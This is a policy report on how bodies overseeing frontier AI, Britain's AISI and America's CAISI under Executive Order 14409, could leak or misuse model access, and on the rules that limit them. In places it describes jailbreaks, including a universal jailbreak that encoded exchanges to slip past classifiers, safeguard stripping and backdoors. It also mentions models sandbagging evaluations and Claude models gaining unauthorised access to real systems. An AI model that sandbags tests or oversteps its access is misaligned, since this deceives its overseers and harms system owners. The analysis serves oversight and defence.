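# Preventing misuse by the bodies that oversee frontier AI

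## What AI overseers hold and how it could be misused

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. An overseer is a public body that tests, supervises or regulates such models, whether or not it has legal powers. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The United States has a testing body within the Commerce Department, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026. Its web page now uses the abbreviation CAISSI, but the main accounts of its testing use CAISI. Both bodies have worked mainly through voluntary agreements with developers. In the European Union, the AI Office can demand access to models under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law.

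Much of this work consists of dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example by finding software flaws or assisting weapons work. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) counts 30 models that AISI assessed between 2023 and 2025. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Some authorities also receive incident reports, in which a developer notifies them that a model has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm.

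The tests and reports are meant to protect the public, but they also leave a small number of officials with material that criminals, rival companies and intelligence services would like to have. Some of those officials have power over the companies that supplied it. The damage a leak or abuse could do depends on what the overseer holds.

### What an overseer may obtain

At a minimum, overseers get the same kind of access as customers. Their testers send prompts and read answers through an ordinary interface, perhaps some days or weeks before the public can. A thief with a tester's login could use the model early and hunt for jailbreaks, prompts that get round its safety training. With enough queries, the thief could also train an imitation on the answers. Hurel and colleagues, whose Google-supported project drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, rate this kind of access as a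 high risk for jailbreaks and a medium risk for theft of the model. Their ratings cover private evaluators and not government regulators, but a login stolen from a regulator could be misused in the same way. An official who misused this access would mainly learn in advance which company is about to release what, and how good it is, which a competitor or a stock trader would pay to know.

Developers normally train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, smaller programs that block dangerous questions and answers. Testers often ask for versions without these protections, because a refusal hides what the model can do. NIST states that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected,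 and the news site CyberScoop reported that OpenAI gave AISI test models without any guardrails. Anyone who gains access to an unprotected version can get dangerous help from it without a jailbreak. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a malicious evaluator could use such a version to help carry out a cyberattack. A government hacking unit could do the same, and its staff might see nothing wrong with doing so.

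Overseers may also hold companies' internal documents. Anthropic gave government testers the design of its safeguards, a record of known vulnerabilities, its detailed list of prohibited requests, and direct access to the scores that its classifiers assign. An attacker could use this material to get around the defences of a product already in public use, and a competitor could use it to save years of engineering. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who reviews several companies may also carry know-how from one to the next without meaning to. An official could use the documents to put pressure on a company, for example by hinting that an embarrassing list of unrepaired weaknesses might reach a procurement office or a newspaper.

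Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them and enough computing power can run and alter it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could strip out the safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale. Research on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, supports the warning, and the AI Security Institute describes removing their safeguards as quick and cheap. No one can recall a copy once it has spread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. However, weights shared with approved outsiders have leaked. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to selected researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. An official who held weights could run the model without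 the developer's monitoring, usage rules or logs.

Hurel and colleagues place test questions and results among the lower-risk kinds of access overall, but they rate accidental exposure of this material as a high risk. If the questions leak, a developer can train a model on them, and the test is then no longer a valid measure of that model. Transcripts can contain hazardous details, for instance about particular pathogens. A thief could use the results to learn which model is worth stealing and which defences failed. CAISI publishes some of its findings, including that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 outperformed the earlier GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, a test of how far a model gets towards a working attack on software. Both defenders and attackers can use that comparison. The same figures for an unreleased American model would help a foreign intelligence service choose its target, and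 an official could leak them selectively to help one company or hurt another.

An incident report describes a failure that has already happened. Anthropic, for example, has reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A full account of such an incident would identify the systems and explain the method, which a reader could then repeat until the weakness was fixed. An official might also use the report to open an unrelated investigation, or save it for a later dispute. Developers who expect this will leave details out of their reports.

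### Who has the weights

The main published accounts of testing by AISI and CAISI describe access to running models. None of them reports that either body holds the weights of a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private), so they support a narrower claim than the common one that overseers "hold model weights".

The most detailed account comes from US AISI and UK AISI (2024), which describes their joint test of OpenAI's o1 model before its release. US AISI later became CAISI. The testers' software sent the model a text prompt, turned the output into a command, ran the command in a sealed-off virtual environment and added the result to the next prompt. This procedure doesn't require a copy of the weights. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the US cyber-defence agency, CISA, reviewed transcripts of the model's behaviour in the American hacking tests. The account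 doesn't mention the agencies sharing anything else.

Overseers do not need to hold a model's weights to inspect it more deeply, either. Charnock and colleagues describe restricted interfaces and on-site visits that let testers examine a model's internal workings while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Anthropic did not list weights among the things it supplied to the two governments.

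NIST says that developers "provide CAISI with models", which could mean either remote access or a copied file. The agreements that CAISI signed in 2026 also support testing in classified environments. A classified network normally has no link to a company's public servers, so these tests seem to need either a copy of the model inside the government's network or a separate installation under the developer's control. The public record does not show which arrangement is used, or who holds the weights in either case.

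A government can host a closed model. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. A machine must hold a model's weights in some form to run it. But Los Alamos uses o3 for national security research and does not oversee OpenAI. Having the machine also does not necessarily mean that its staff can copy the weights, because a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip, can process data that the machine's operator cannot read.

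When CAISI tests an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, it can hold the weights, but anyone can download them. The only secrets it could lose in that case are its own methods and unpublished results.

### Leakage, coercion and mission creep

Leakage is the loss of an overseer's sensitive information through hacking, insiders, carelessness or improper sharing. Suppose a tester copies a list of working jailbreaks to a personal laptop to finish a report at home, and a burglar steals the laptop. The developer may not learn of the loss until strangers start using the list. Hurel and colleagues single out stolen logins, and accounts left open after a test ends, as weaknesses that make every other risk worse.

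State coercion is the use of access, information or regulatory power to force a company to do something the law does not require. For example, an official might tell a developer that testing of its new model will run past the launch date unless the company drops a contract term against domestic surveillance. A lawful order, even an unwelcome one, is not coercion in this sense. The hard cases are those in which officials have the power to act but use a pretext to justify it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, argues that developers are badly placed to resist because each one negotiates alone. A company that the government has just labelled a supply-chain risk has little leverage to refuse a request, even a nominally voluntary one.

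Mission creep is the use of powers or information for purposes beyond the ones they were granted for. For example, an overseer might measure a model's hacking ability to judge its safeguards. A year later, a military unit could obtain the same scores, and the same model without its safeguards, to choose a tool for its own attacks. This could happen even if everyone involved had a security clearance and nobody stole anything. The usual protection is purpose limitation, a rule that information collected for one task may not be used for another without new authorization.

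CAISI's published duties serve different purposes. It is to evaluate models in coordination with the Defense Department and the Intelligence Community, and also to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. NIST adds that evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security. This brings in specialist knowledge but also exposes findings to agencies with other missions. The government assigned CAISI's duties openly, so having several is not itself mission creep. It would become mission creep if material that a developer provided for a safety test were used to brief trade negotiators.

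### Why overseers ask for deep access

An overseer could avoid many of these dangers by asking for less access, but Charnock and colleagues describe what it would lose. Testers using an ordinary interface see only the model's answers to the prompts they try, which are a tiny sample of the possible inputs. Such methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on unwanted behaviour). The most important error is the false negative, in which a test misses a dangerous ability. A model that refuses to discuss a pathogen may lack the knowledge or may only have been trained to refuse, and it is hard to tell which while the refusals are in place. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, can reveal abilities that prompting misses. Readings from inside the model can reveal problems that never appear in its answers. More access and time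 also help prevent the opposite error, in which testers overstate a danger and a developer holds back a model unnecessarily.

Anthropic's experience supports this. Government testers first developed attacks on unprotected versions of its models, then refined them against stronger defences. They produced a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many harmful requests, which encoded the exchange so that the classifiers did not detect it. Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards rather than patching them against that one attack. The company has an interest in praising the partnership, but its admission that outsiders broke through its defences is better evidence than general praise would be.

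Evaluators also need enough time with a model. The version of o1 that the two institutes tested in 2024 had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, and the testers had to adapt their software during a short period of access. They wrote that longer evaluations could give clearer conclusions. According to Charnock and colleagues, AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

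A newer reason for deep access is that models may recognise a test and understate what they can do, which is called "sandbagging". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists evaluations that still work when models sandbag among its priorities, along with secure access for independent third parties. Rost (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that even full access to weights and training logs does not solve the problem. Deep access is probably necessary for reliable tests but not sufficient.

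Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage the security risks with restricted interfaces, temporary accounts and non-disclosure agreements. These measures work well against a contractor, whom a developer can sue or replace. A non-disclosure agreement offers much weaker protection against misuse by the state itself, because a government can classify the dispute, change the law or retaliate elsewhere.

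### Where one remedy undoes another

Secrecy reduces leaks, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing when officials coerce a company. RUSI raises this objection to Executive Order 14409, under which the American government seeks early access to models above a classified threshold. A company whose model is above the threshold cannot easily show that officials set it unfairly, and its competitors cannot see whether they would be treated the same way. RUSI contrasts this with the EU's AI Office, whose powers to request information and conduct evaluations are set out in published law.

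A government can avoid part of this conflict by publishing the rules and keeping the jailbreaks secret. The rest is harder to avoid, because a developer that accuses an official of misrepresenting a test result has to show the result to somebody, and every judge, auditor or legislator who sees it adds to the risk of a leak.

Hurel and colleagues recommend both session logs and data-destruction clauses to protect against model theft, but the two can conflict. A log lets an investigator reconstruct who did what, but a log of successful attacks is itself worth stealing. Destroying it removes that risk but also destroys the evidence. Strict purpose limitation, which allows data to be used only for the purpose it was collected for, could stop an overseer from warning a cyber-defence agency about a software flaw found during a test. An emergency exception would allow the warning, but officials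 who wanted the data for other purposes could also claim an emergency.

### Five questions for any overseer

Rost, who compares six ways of governing AI systems, borrows two standards from political theory. Accountability requires that others can observe a body's conduct, and that the body has to justify itself to a competent forum that can impose consequences. Non-domination requires that the people affected by a decision can in practice challenge, review and override it. Both standards apply equally well to overseers. They lead to five practical questions, which apply to AI overseers and to older institutions with comparable secrets or powers, such as bank supervisors, intelligence agencies and arms inspectors.

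1. What does the body hold? An overseer that only queries a running model cannot lose the weights, though it can lose a login, a transcript or a list of weaknesses. The answer sets the scale of the worst case.
2. Which rule limits its use? A statute, a contract and an internal policy may contain the same words and differ in who can change them. An agency can rewrite its own policy in an afternoon. The rule also has to cover recipients, because a limit on the overseer achieves little if another agency can take a copy and use it freely.
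3. Who checks? A checker needs to see the logs and some of the secrets, and needs enough technical knowledge to understand them. One who relies on the overseer's own summaries will mostly find what the overseer has already noticed.
4. Who can remove the checker? If the minister who wants a favour from a developer can also dismiss the inspector, or cut the inspector's budget, the check will be weakest when the pressure is greatest.
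5. What remedy does an injured party have? A developer might want an unlawful demand cancelled, an official disciplined or a loss made good. Speed matters as well, since a court victory two years after a blocked release may be worth very little. Members of the public are in a weaker position: someone whose hospital loses its records to a stolen model may never learn that the model came from an overseer, and money paid to the developer does not bring the weights back.

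## Britain's AI Security Institute: access by agreement

The British government set up AISI in November 2023 and gave it no legal power over the companies whose models it tests. Ministers described it as "not a regulator" in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). It would not certify any system as safe or be responsible for decisions to release one, and it would exchange information with companies "on a voluntary basis".

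In November 2026 a House of Commons committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for frontier AI, one of which was that there was still no statutory power to obtain models. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that it will learn of incidents, or that a developer will act when it disagrees with AISI about a model's safety.

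Developers still have reasons to agree to give access. A company that wants to know whether its model could help someone make a nerve agent needs advice from people who know how nerve agents are made, and much of that knowledge is secret. The department argued in 2023 that only governments could run tests of this kind. AISI also finds faults that developers would like to fix before hackers find them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through testing before release. Developers probably have a political motive too, since a company that already gives the government access to its models can argue that a law requiring this is unnecessary.

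These reasons have not always been enough. In 2024, MPs raised concerns about press reports that AISI had been unable to test some models before release, according to Computer Weekly. Developers had agreed to such testing at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023.

### What AISI tests and publishes

AISI ran several kinds of test on the 30 models it assessed in its first two years. Its founding document set four priorities: whether a model could help criminals or weapon-makers, how well its safeguards hold up, whether it could escape human control, and what harm it might do to society, for instance through biased answers.

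AISI publishes research, some joint reports on named models, and general trends. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, reported one of these trends to Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). The length of the hacking tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and the most recent models had improved faster still. At the five-month rate, a developer whose model can manage a half-hour task would have one that can manage a two-hour task ten months later. AISI also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes use.

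AISI withholds most of the detail of its evaluations. When it published results for five models in May 2024, it replaced their names with colours. A government paper from the same year on AISI's approach to evaluations gave two main reasons for withholding material: people who knew the methods could manipulate the tests, and some findings contain companies' proprietary information or relate to national security.

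MPs were not satisfied with this. The commentary *Will UK’s unique AI regulatory model survive its election* records that a Commons committee asked AISI to name the models it had tested before release, summarise the results, and disclose whether it had asked for changes. Reporting a total of 30 models meets none of these requests. The government has good reasons to withhold test questions and working jailbreaks, but those reasons are much weaker for withholding the name of a model already on sale, or the fact that its developer ignored a request to fix it.

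AISI's dependence on developers' consent may explain some of this reticence. A developer that looks bad in a published report can decline to supply its next model, so AISI has a reason to be tactful. There is no direct evidence that AISI has softened a finding for this reason, but the problem is familiar elsewhere in the field. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, told the prime minister in November 2026 that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence that an evaluator published about the company's safety methods (Byrne 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

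AISI is freer to speak about the industry as a whole. In the same session, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read out parts of a letter in which AISI warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The government published the letter that week.

### Law, contract and policy

The rules that protect developers from AISI vary considerably in strength, because Parliament made some, companies negotiated others, and ministers or officials can rewrite the rest.

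The criminal law is the hardest to change. AISI's civil servants come under the Official Secrets Act 1989, which makes it an offence to disclose certain kinds of official information without authority. For people outside the intelligence services, the disclosure generally has to be damaging and concern security and intelligence, defence, international relations or crime. A company's trade secret does not qualify just because it is valuable. An official who passed a working jailbreak to a hacker could well be guilty under the provisions on crime, but one who told a rival company about a launch date probably would not be. The developer could still sue for breach of confidence. The Act has no public-interest defence, which discourages leaks but could equally deter an official who wanted to tell a newspaper that a minister was misusing test results.

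The Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives anyone the right to request information a department holds, but the department may refuse on listed grounds, which include commercial interests, national security and information received in confidence. Officials who cite commercial interests must weigh the harm of disclosure against the public interest in it. These exemptions let AISI refuse a journalist's request for a company's documents, but they do not stop it from giving the same documents to another part of government. A refused requester can complain to the Information Commissioner, who is independent of AISI and can order disclosure in many cases. The exemption for information that comes from or relates to the intelligence agencies is much wider and requires no weighing of the public interest, so outsiders can find out less about AISI as it works more closely with those agencies.

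The National Audit Office and parliamentary committees are the two outside bodies that can examine AISI's work. The National Audit Office audits government departments and can investigate whether they spend money well, and ministers cannot dismiss its head. It is better placed to judge whether a testing programme was worth its cost than to trace who read a particular transcript. Parliamentary committees can ask broader questions. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's record of its 13 October hearing, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), lists AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, as a witness an hour after representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. MPs can embarrass a minister and publish what they learn, but they cannot undo a misuse of information and will rarely hear of one unless somebody tells them.

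Agreements with developers cover some of what the statutes leave out. The government has published memoranda of understanding with several companies, but these are mostly statements of intent. The one it signed with OpenAI in July 2025 is expressly voluntary and not legally binding. The detailed terms on which companies give AISI access to their models do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell how long AISI may keep a transcript or which agencies may see it. A developer that thought AISI had broken those terms might have a claim in court, but refusing access to its next model would be a quicker remedy.

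The remaining safeguards are policy, including the rules on publication, the promise to take no part in release decisions, and staff vetting. In its job advertisements, AISI has asked for the basic civil service background check, preferred applicants who could pass a counter-terrorism check, and asked for higher clearance for some posts. AISI is part of a government department and has no separate legal existence, so ministers can change its remit, budget or leadership without a vote in Parliament.

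Purpose limitation is the weakest point. The founding document provides for AISI to share findings with policymakers, regulators, private companies, international partners and the public "as appropriate", and to give technical support to other parts of government. The passage on sharing does not restrict how recipients may use the findings. The unpublished agreements may contain such a restriction, but a developer would be relying on a contract with the same government that receives the information.

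None of these rules deals with accidents during tests. Narayan told Parliament that AISI was among the organisations that had reported AI agents taking consequential actions that their operators had not intended. An overseer that runs powerful agents for hours with little supervision can cause harm even if its staff leak nothing.

### From safety to security

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, replaced "Safety" in AISI's name with "Security". He announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would run a new team on criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office (the interior ministry) and work with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

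The government presented this as a sharper focus on the threats that matter most to citizens, and Kyle said AISI's work would not change. His claim is hard to reconcile with the original plan, which listed biased outputs, discrimination and psychological harm among the subjects for evaluation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, objected that the government had cut bias out of AISI's scope. People who lose a job or a loan because of a biased system are harmed even when there is no threat to national security.

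The change is less clearly mission creep than it first looks, because security was part of the job from the start. The founding document put "both AI safety and security" in scope, and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sat on the advisory board of the taskforce that came before AISI. The government also made the change publicly. AISI's letter to Burnham was largely about loss of control, though critics could reasonably have feared that the new name would push out research on it.

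The new partnerships make mission creep easier, because military and intelligence agencies could want AISI's hacking results for their own operations. Published accounts of AISI's work don't describe any such use, but it would probably be kept secret.

AISI's remit may widen again. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help set the standards that firms must meet to test AI for critical infrastructure, and want the national accreditation body to certify the firms that meet them. They accept that this would need a "conscious political decision". The change would also give AISI commercial influence it now lacks, since a company's sales could depend on standards that AISI had helped write.

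### The White House request

The dispute of autumn 2026 tested the voluntary model. Anthropic had already released its Claude Mythos 5.1 model without giving it to AISI. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the company announced it was limiting the model to a group of American organisations and promised to work with the US government on wider access.

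On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed, and de Zoete acknowledged that AISI did not have the company's model. OpenAI declined to comment.

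A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. This is a serious reason if a model is good at finding flaws in software, because each additional group of testers is another possible source of a leak. But the official also cited the fact that these were American companies, which has nothing to do with leaks, and said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the policy was fairly recent, since the American and British institutes had tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release in 2024.

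On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position. The newspaper attributed the change to private lobbying by Narayan and reported that AISI could again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The early accounts of the reversal rely on that one report. Reuters had no immediate response from the companies or President Trump's representatives (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).

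Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the interval between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The real gap was probably longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the Politico report. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the request also covered the models launched on 22 September, which were already out by the time of the reversal. If AISI had not seen them by then, it had lost the chance to test them before release.

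The US government, not AISI, may have coerced the companies by making the request. Most reports describe a request, while Butcher describes an order, and none identifies a legal instrument. A company could in principle have refused. However, Bloomberg had reported that the US government blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, so Anthropic had good reason to take a request seriously.

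AISI has nothing comparable to threaten a developer with. If one of its officials demanded a favour in return for finishing a test on time, the company could end the test and launch the model anyway. Other parts of the British government have more leverage through contracts and regulation, which AISI does not control. The same lack of power meant that AISI could not get the models back on its own, because its access depended on the developers' consent, which turned out to depend on Washington's.

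### Whether Parliament should give AISI powers

After the 2024 election, the government agreed that Britain needed AI-specific legislation and promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It had not done so by the time of the autumn dispute. Narayan wrote to Byrne on 23 September that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go.

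The most readily available legislation is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Butcher reported in October that Narayan would announce amendments to tighten the duty on operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticised a more far-reaching clause that the government proposed in mid-October. According to Smith, it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This would be a large change from access by agreement, whichever public body used the power.

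On 30 November Burnham told MPs that independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, should be able to check whether developers were managing risks. But a week later, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests, arguing that if Britain legislated alone, it could restrict its own access to technology developed overseas. The two positions are compatible if Burnham wants an international agreement and Reynolds objects only to Britain acting alone, but AISI would then have no powers until other countries agreed.

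Reynolds's worry is reasonable, since a developer that disliked British testing could launch later in Britain or not at all. But the autumn dispute weakens the argument, because Britain lost access without having passed any such law. A legal power might not have prevented the loss, however. Anthropic, an American company, would have faced a British demand and an American request at the same time, and the US government had already shown it could restrict the company. A statute would help most with models that a developer badly wants to sell in Britain, and least with a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic at first offered only to American organisations.

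Compulsory access would also remove developers' main protection against AISI, their ability to stop cooperating. To replace it, Parliament would have to set legal limits on what officials may do with a model and give developers a quick way to challenge a demand.

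## American testing moves into a classified process

CAISI, like AISI, began with voluntary agreements. The first two, signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and left out some leading developers. Google, xAI and Microsoft had also submitted models by June 2026, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

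CAISI published some of its evaluations, including reports on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. Outsiders could read how it had tested a model and dispute its conclusions.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces the order to Anthropic's announcement.

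### Section 3, step by step

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), puts three departments in charge of testing: the Treasury, the Defense Department acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through the cyber-defence agency CISA. It does not mention CAISI, but it requires the departments to consult several other officials, including the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

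The agencies first build a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". CAISI also works on biological and chemical risks, but the benchmark covers only hacking, so the ability to help someone make a pathogen would not make a model "covered".

The director of the NSA then makes the determination, after consulting other officials. The order's sentence on this is loosely drafted. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu reads it to mean that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Senator Ted Budd (2026) reads it to mean that the director also decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The order doesn't name anyone a developer could appeal to.

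A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in May that the period in an earlier draft was at least 90 days. The 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets it. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 March, for example, the government's access could begin on 30 January. The order sets no date by which everyone else must have the model, and it does not specify that the government's access ends on 1 March.

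The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get early access so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order contains no criteria for choosing them. It states that nothing in the section authorizes a compulsory licence or "preclearance" for new models.

### One clause of protection

The one protection the order gives developers when they hand over a model is that the arrangements must meet "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements".

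Most of that list concerns leakage. Rules on confidentiality and nondisclosure require officials to keep secrets, while rules on cybersecurity and insider risk address hackers and employees who might sell what they see. These are sensible requirements, but because the rules need only be "appropriate", the agencies bound by them will decide what they contain. The clause does not require access logs, deletion of the material afterwards, or an outside inspector. It also doesn't cover the trusted partners' access or the assessments that the agencies write themselves.

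Protection against mission creep depends on the word "use", but the order never states what the government's access is for, so officials' uses can't be judged against a stated purpose. The word is also ambiguous. It may call for rules on what officials do with the model, or it may belong with "intellectual-property" and cover only what they do with the company's code and trade secrets. On the narrower reading, an NSA unit could use a submitted model to look for weaknesses in a foreign government's network without breaking any rule the clause requires.

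Congress wrote a stronger rule for comparable material in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to warn the government about hacking threats. The act lists the purposes for which agencies may use those warnings and largely bars them from using the information to regulate a company's lawful activities.

Under Section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government or its officials. This provision, which most executive orders include, means a developer could not sue simply because the NSA had ignored the safeguard clause. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential information without legal authority, but only the government can prosecute. The Act would also probably not stop agencies from sharing the information with each other for official purposes. A signed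 access agreement might support a claim for breach of contract, but courts that hear such claims against the federal government usually award money rather than order officials to stop.

### The halt to publication

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. The administration had reportedly told it to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

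Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter to two White House officials on 26 June. He argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He called the NSA's expertise "world-class" and asked the White House to let the agency work with CAISI and to allow CAISI to publish "to the extent possible".

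His examples are easy cases because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and test them, so a report on their flaws reveals little that a determined attacker could not find out. A report on an unreleased American model could do more harm. CAISI's published evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3 probably came after the instruction, so the halt may have been temporary or partial. If CAISI can now publish only on foreign models, the public has lost the reports that would help it judge how the government treats American companies.

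### The framework few people have read

The order told the agencies to design the voluntary framework within 60 days, and they met the deadline. The order classified the benchmark but not the framework, and people outside the industry expected to see the framework. An official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

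People briefed at White House meetings on 4 August described parts of the framework to Axios. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. The government would store the models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the models. They encouraged companies to submit models shortly before release, which limits the damage from a leak because the public will soon have the model anyway.

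These measures, especially the logs, fill some of the gaps in the safeguard clause. But none of the accounts identifies anyone outside the reviewing agencies who may read the logs, and dividing the review among several offices makes it harder to hold any one official responsible.

The framework exempts open-weight models. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials had told executives from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI that they were considering a change.

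Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. But by September, even the companies the White House had consulted were essentially relying on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Such a company would struggle to show that an official had demanded something the framework did not allow.

### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that works against authoritarian government, requested the framework from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) says the group wants the text, the terms of participation, the names of participants and the criteria for access, but not the classified tests or thresholds. The group also asked for an injunction to speed up the response. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*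 (2026) argues that companies were releasing models so quickly that each review would be over before anyone could examine the rules.

On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The government still had to supply an index describing each record. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, summarizes the index.

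The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly under the national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified information. An official called the framework unclassified in August, so either someone classified it later, which the rules sometimes allow, or the national security claim is weak. The government also cited exemptions for internal advice and for information protected by another law.

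Protect Democracy had asked for records showing the legal authority for the framework. The government identified one such record, a draft of an executive order from May that included discussion with the Justice Department's legal advisers, and withheld it as well.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds by early November. A judge in such a case can test the government's claims by reading the withheld pages in private. But judges usually defer to officials on classification, and a ruling could take months.

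### Choosing the trusted partners

The other 28 records are messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners that the government had cleared for early access to a model. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists that it received for national security purposes. This suggests that companies propose customers and officials approve them, so the order's word "collaborate" may overstate the companies' role.

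The earliest message dates from 25 June, five weeks before the agencies finished the framework. The next day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the general public, saying the government had asked it to. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. Trusted partners had also been the first to regain access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, after an export-control order of 12 June led Anthropic to withdraw it.

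De Mooy (2026) wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that roughly 100 organizations had access by early August, but the government had published no eligibility criteria. Early access can be very valuable. A bank that gets a strong model two weeks before its competitors can find and repair flaws in its software before criminals have the same tool. A software company could spend those weeks building a product.

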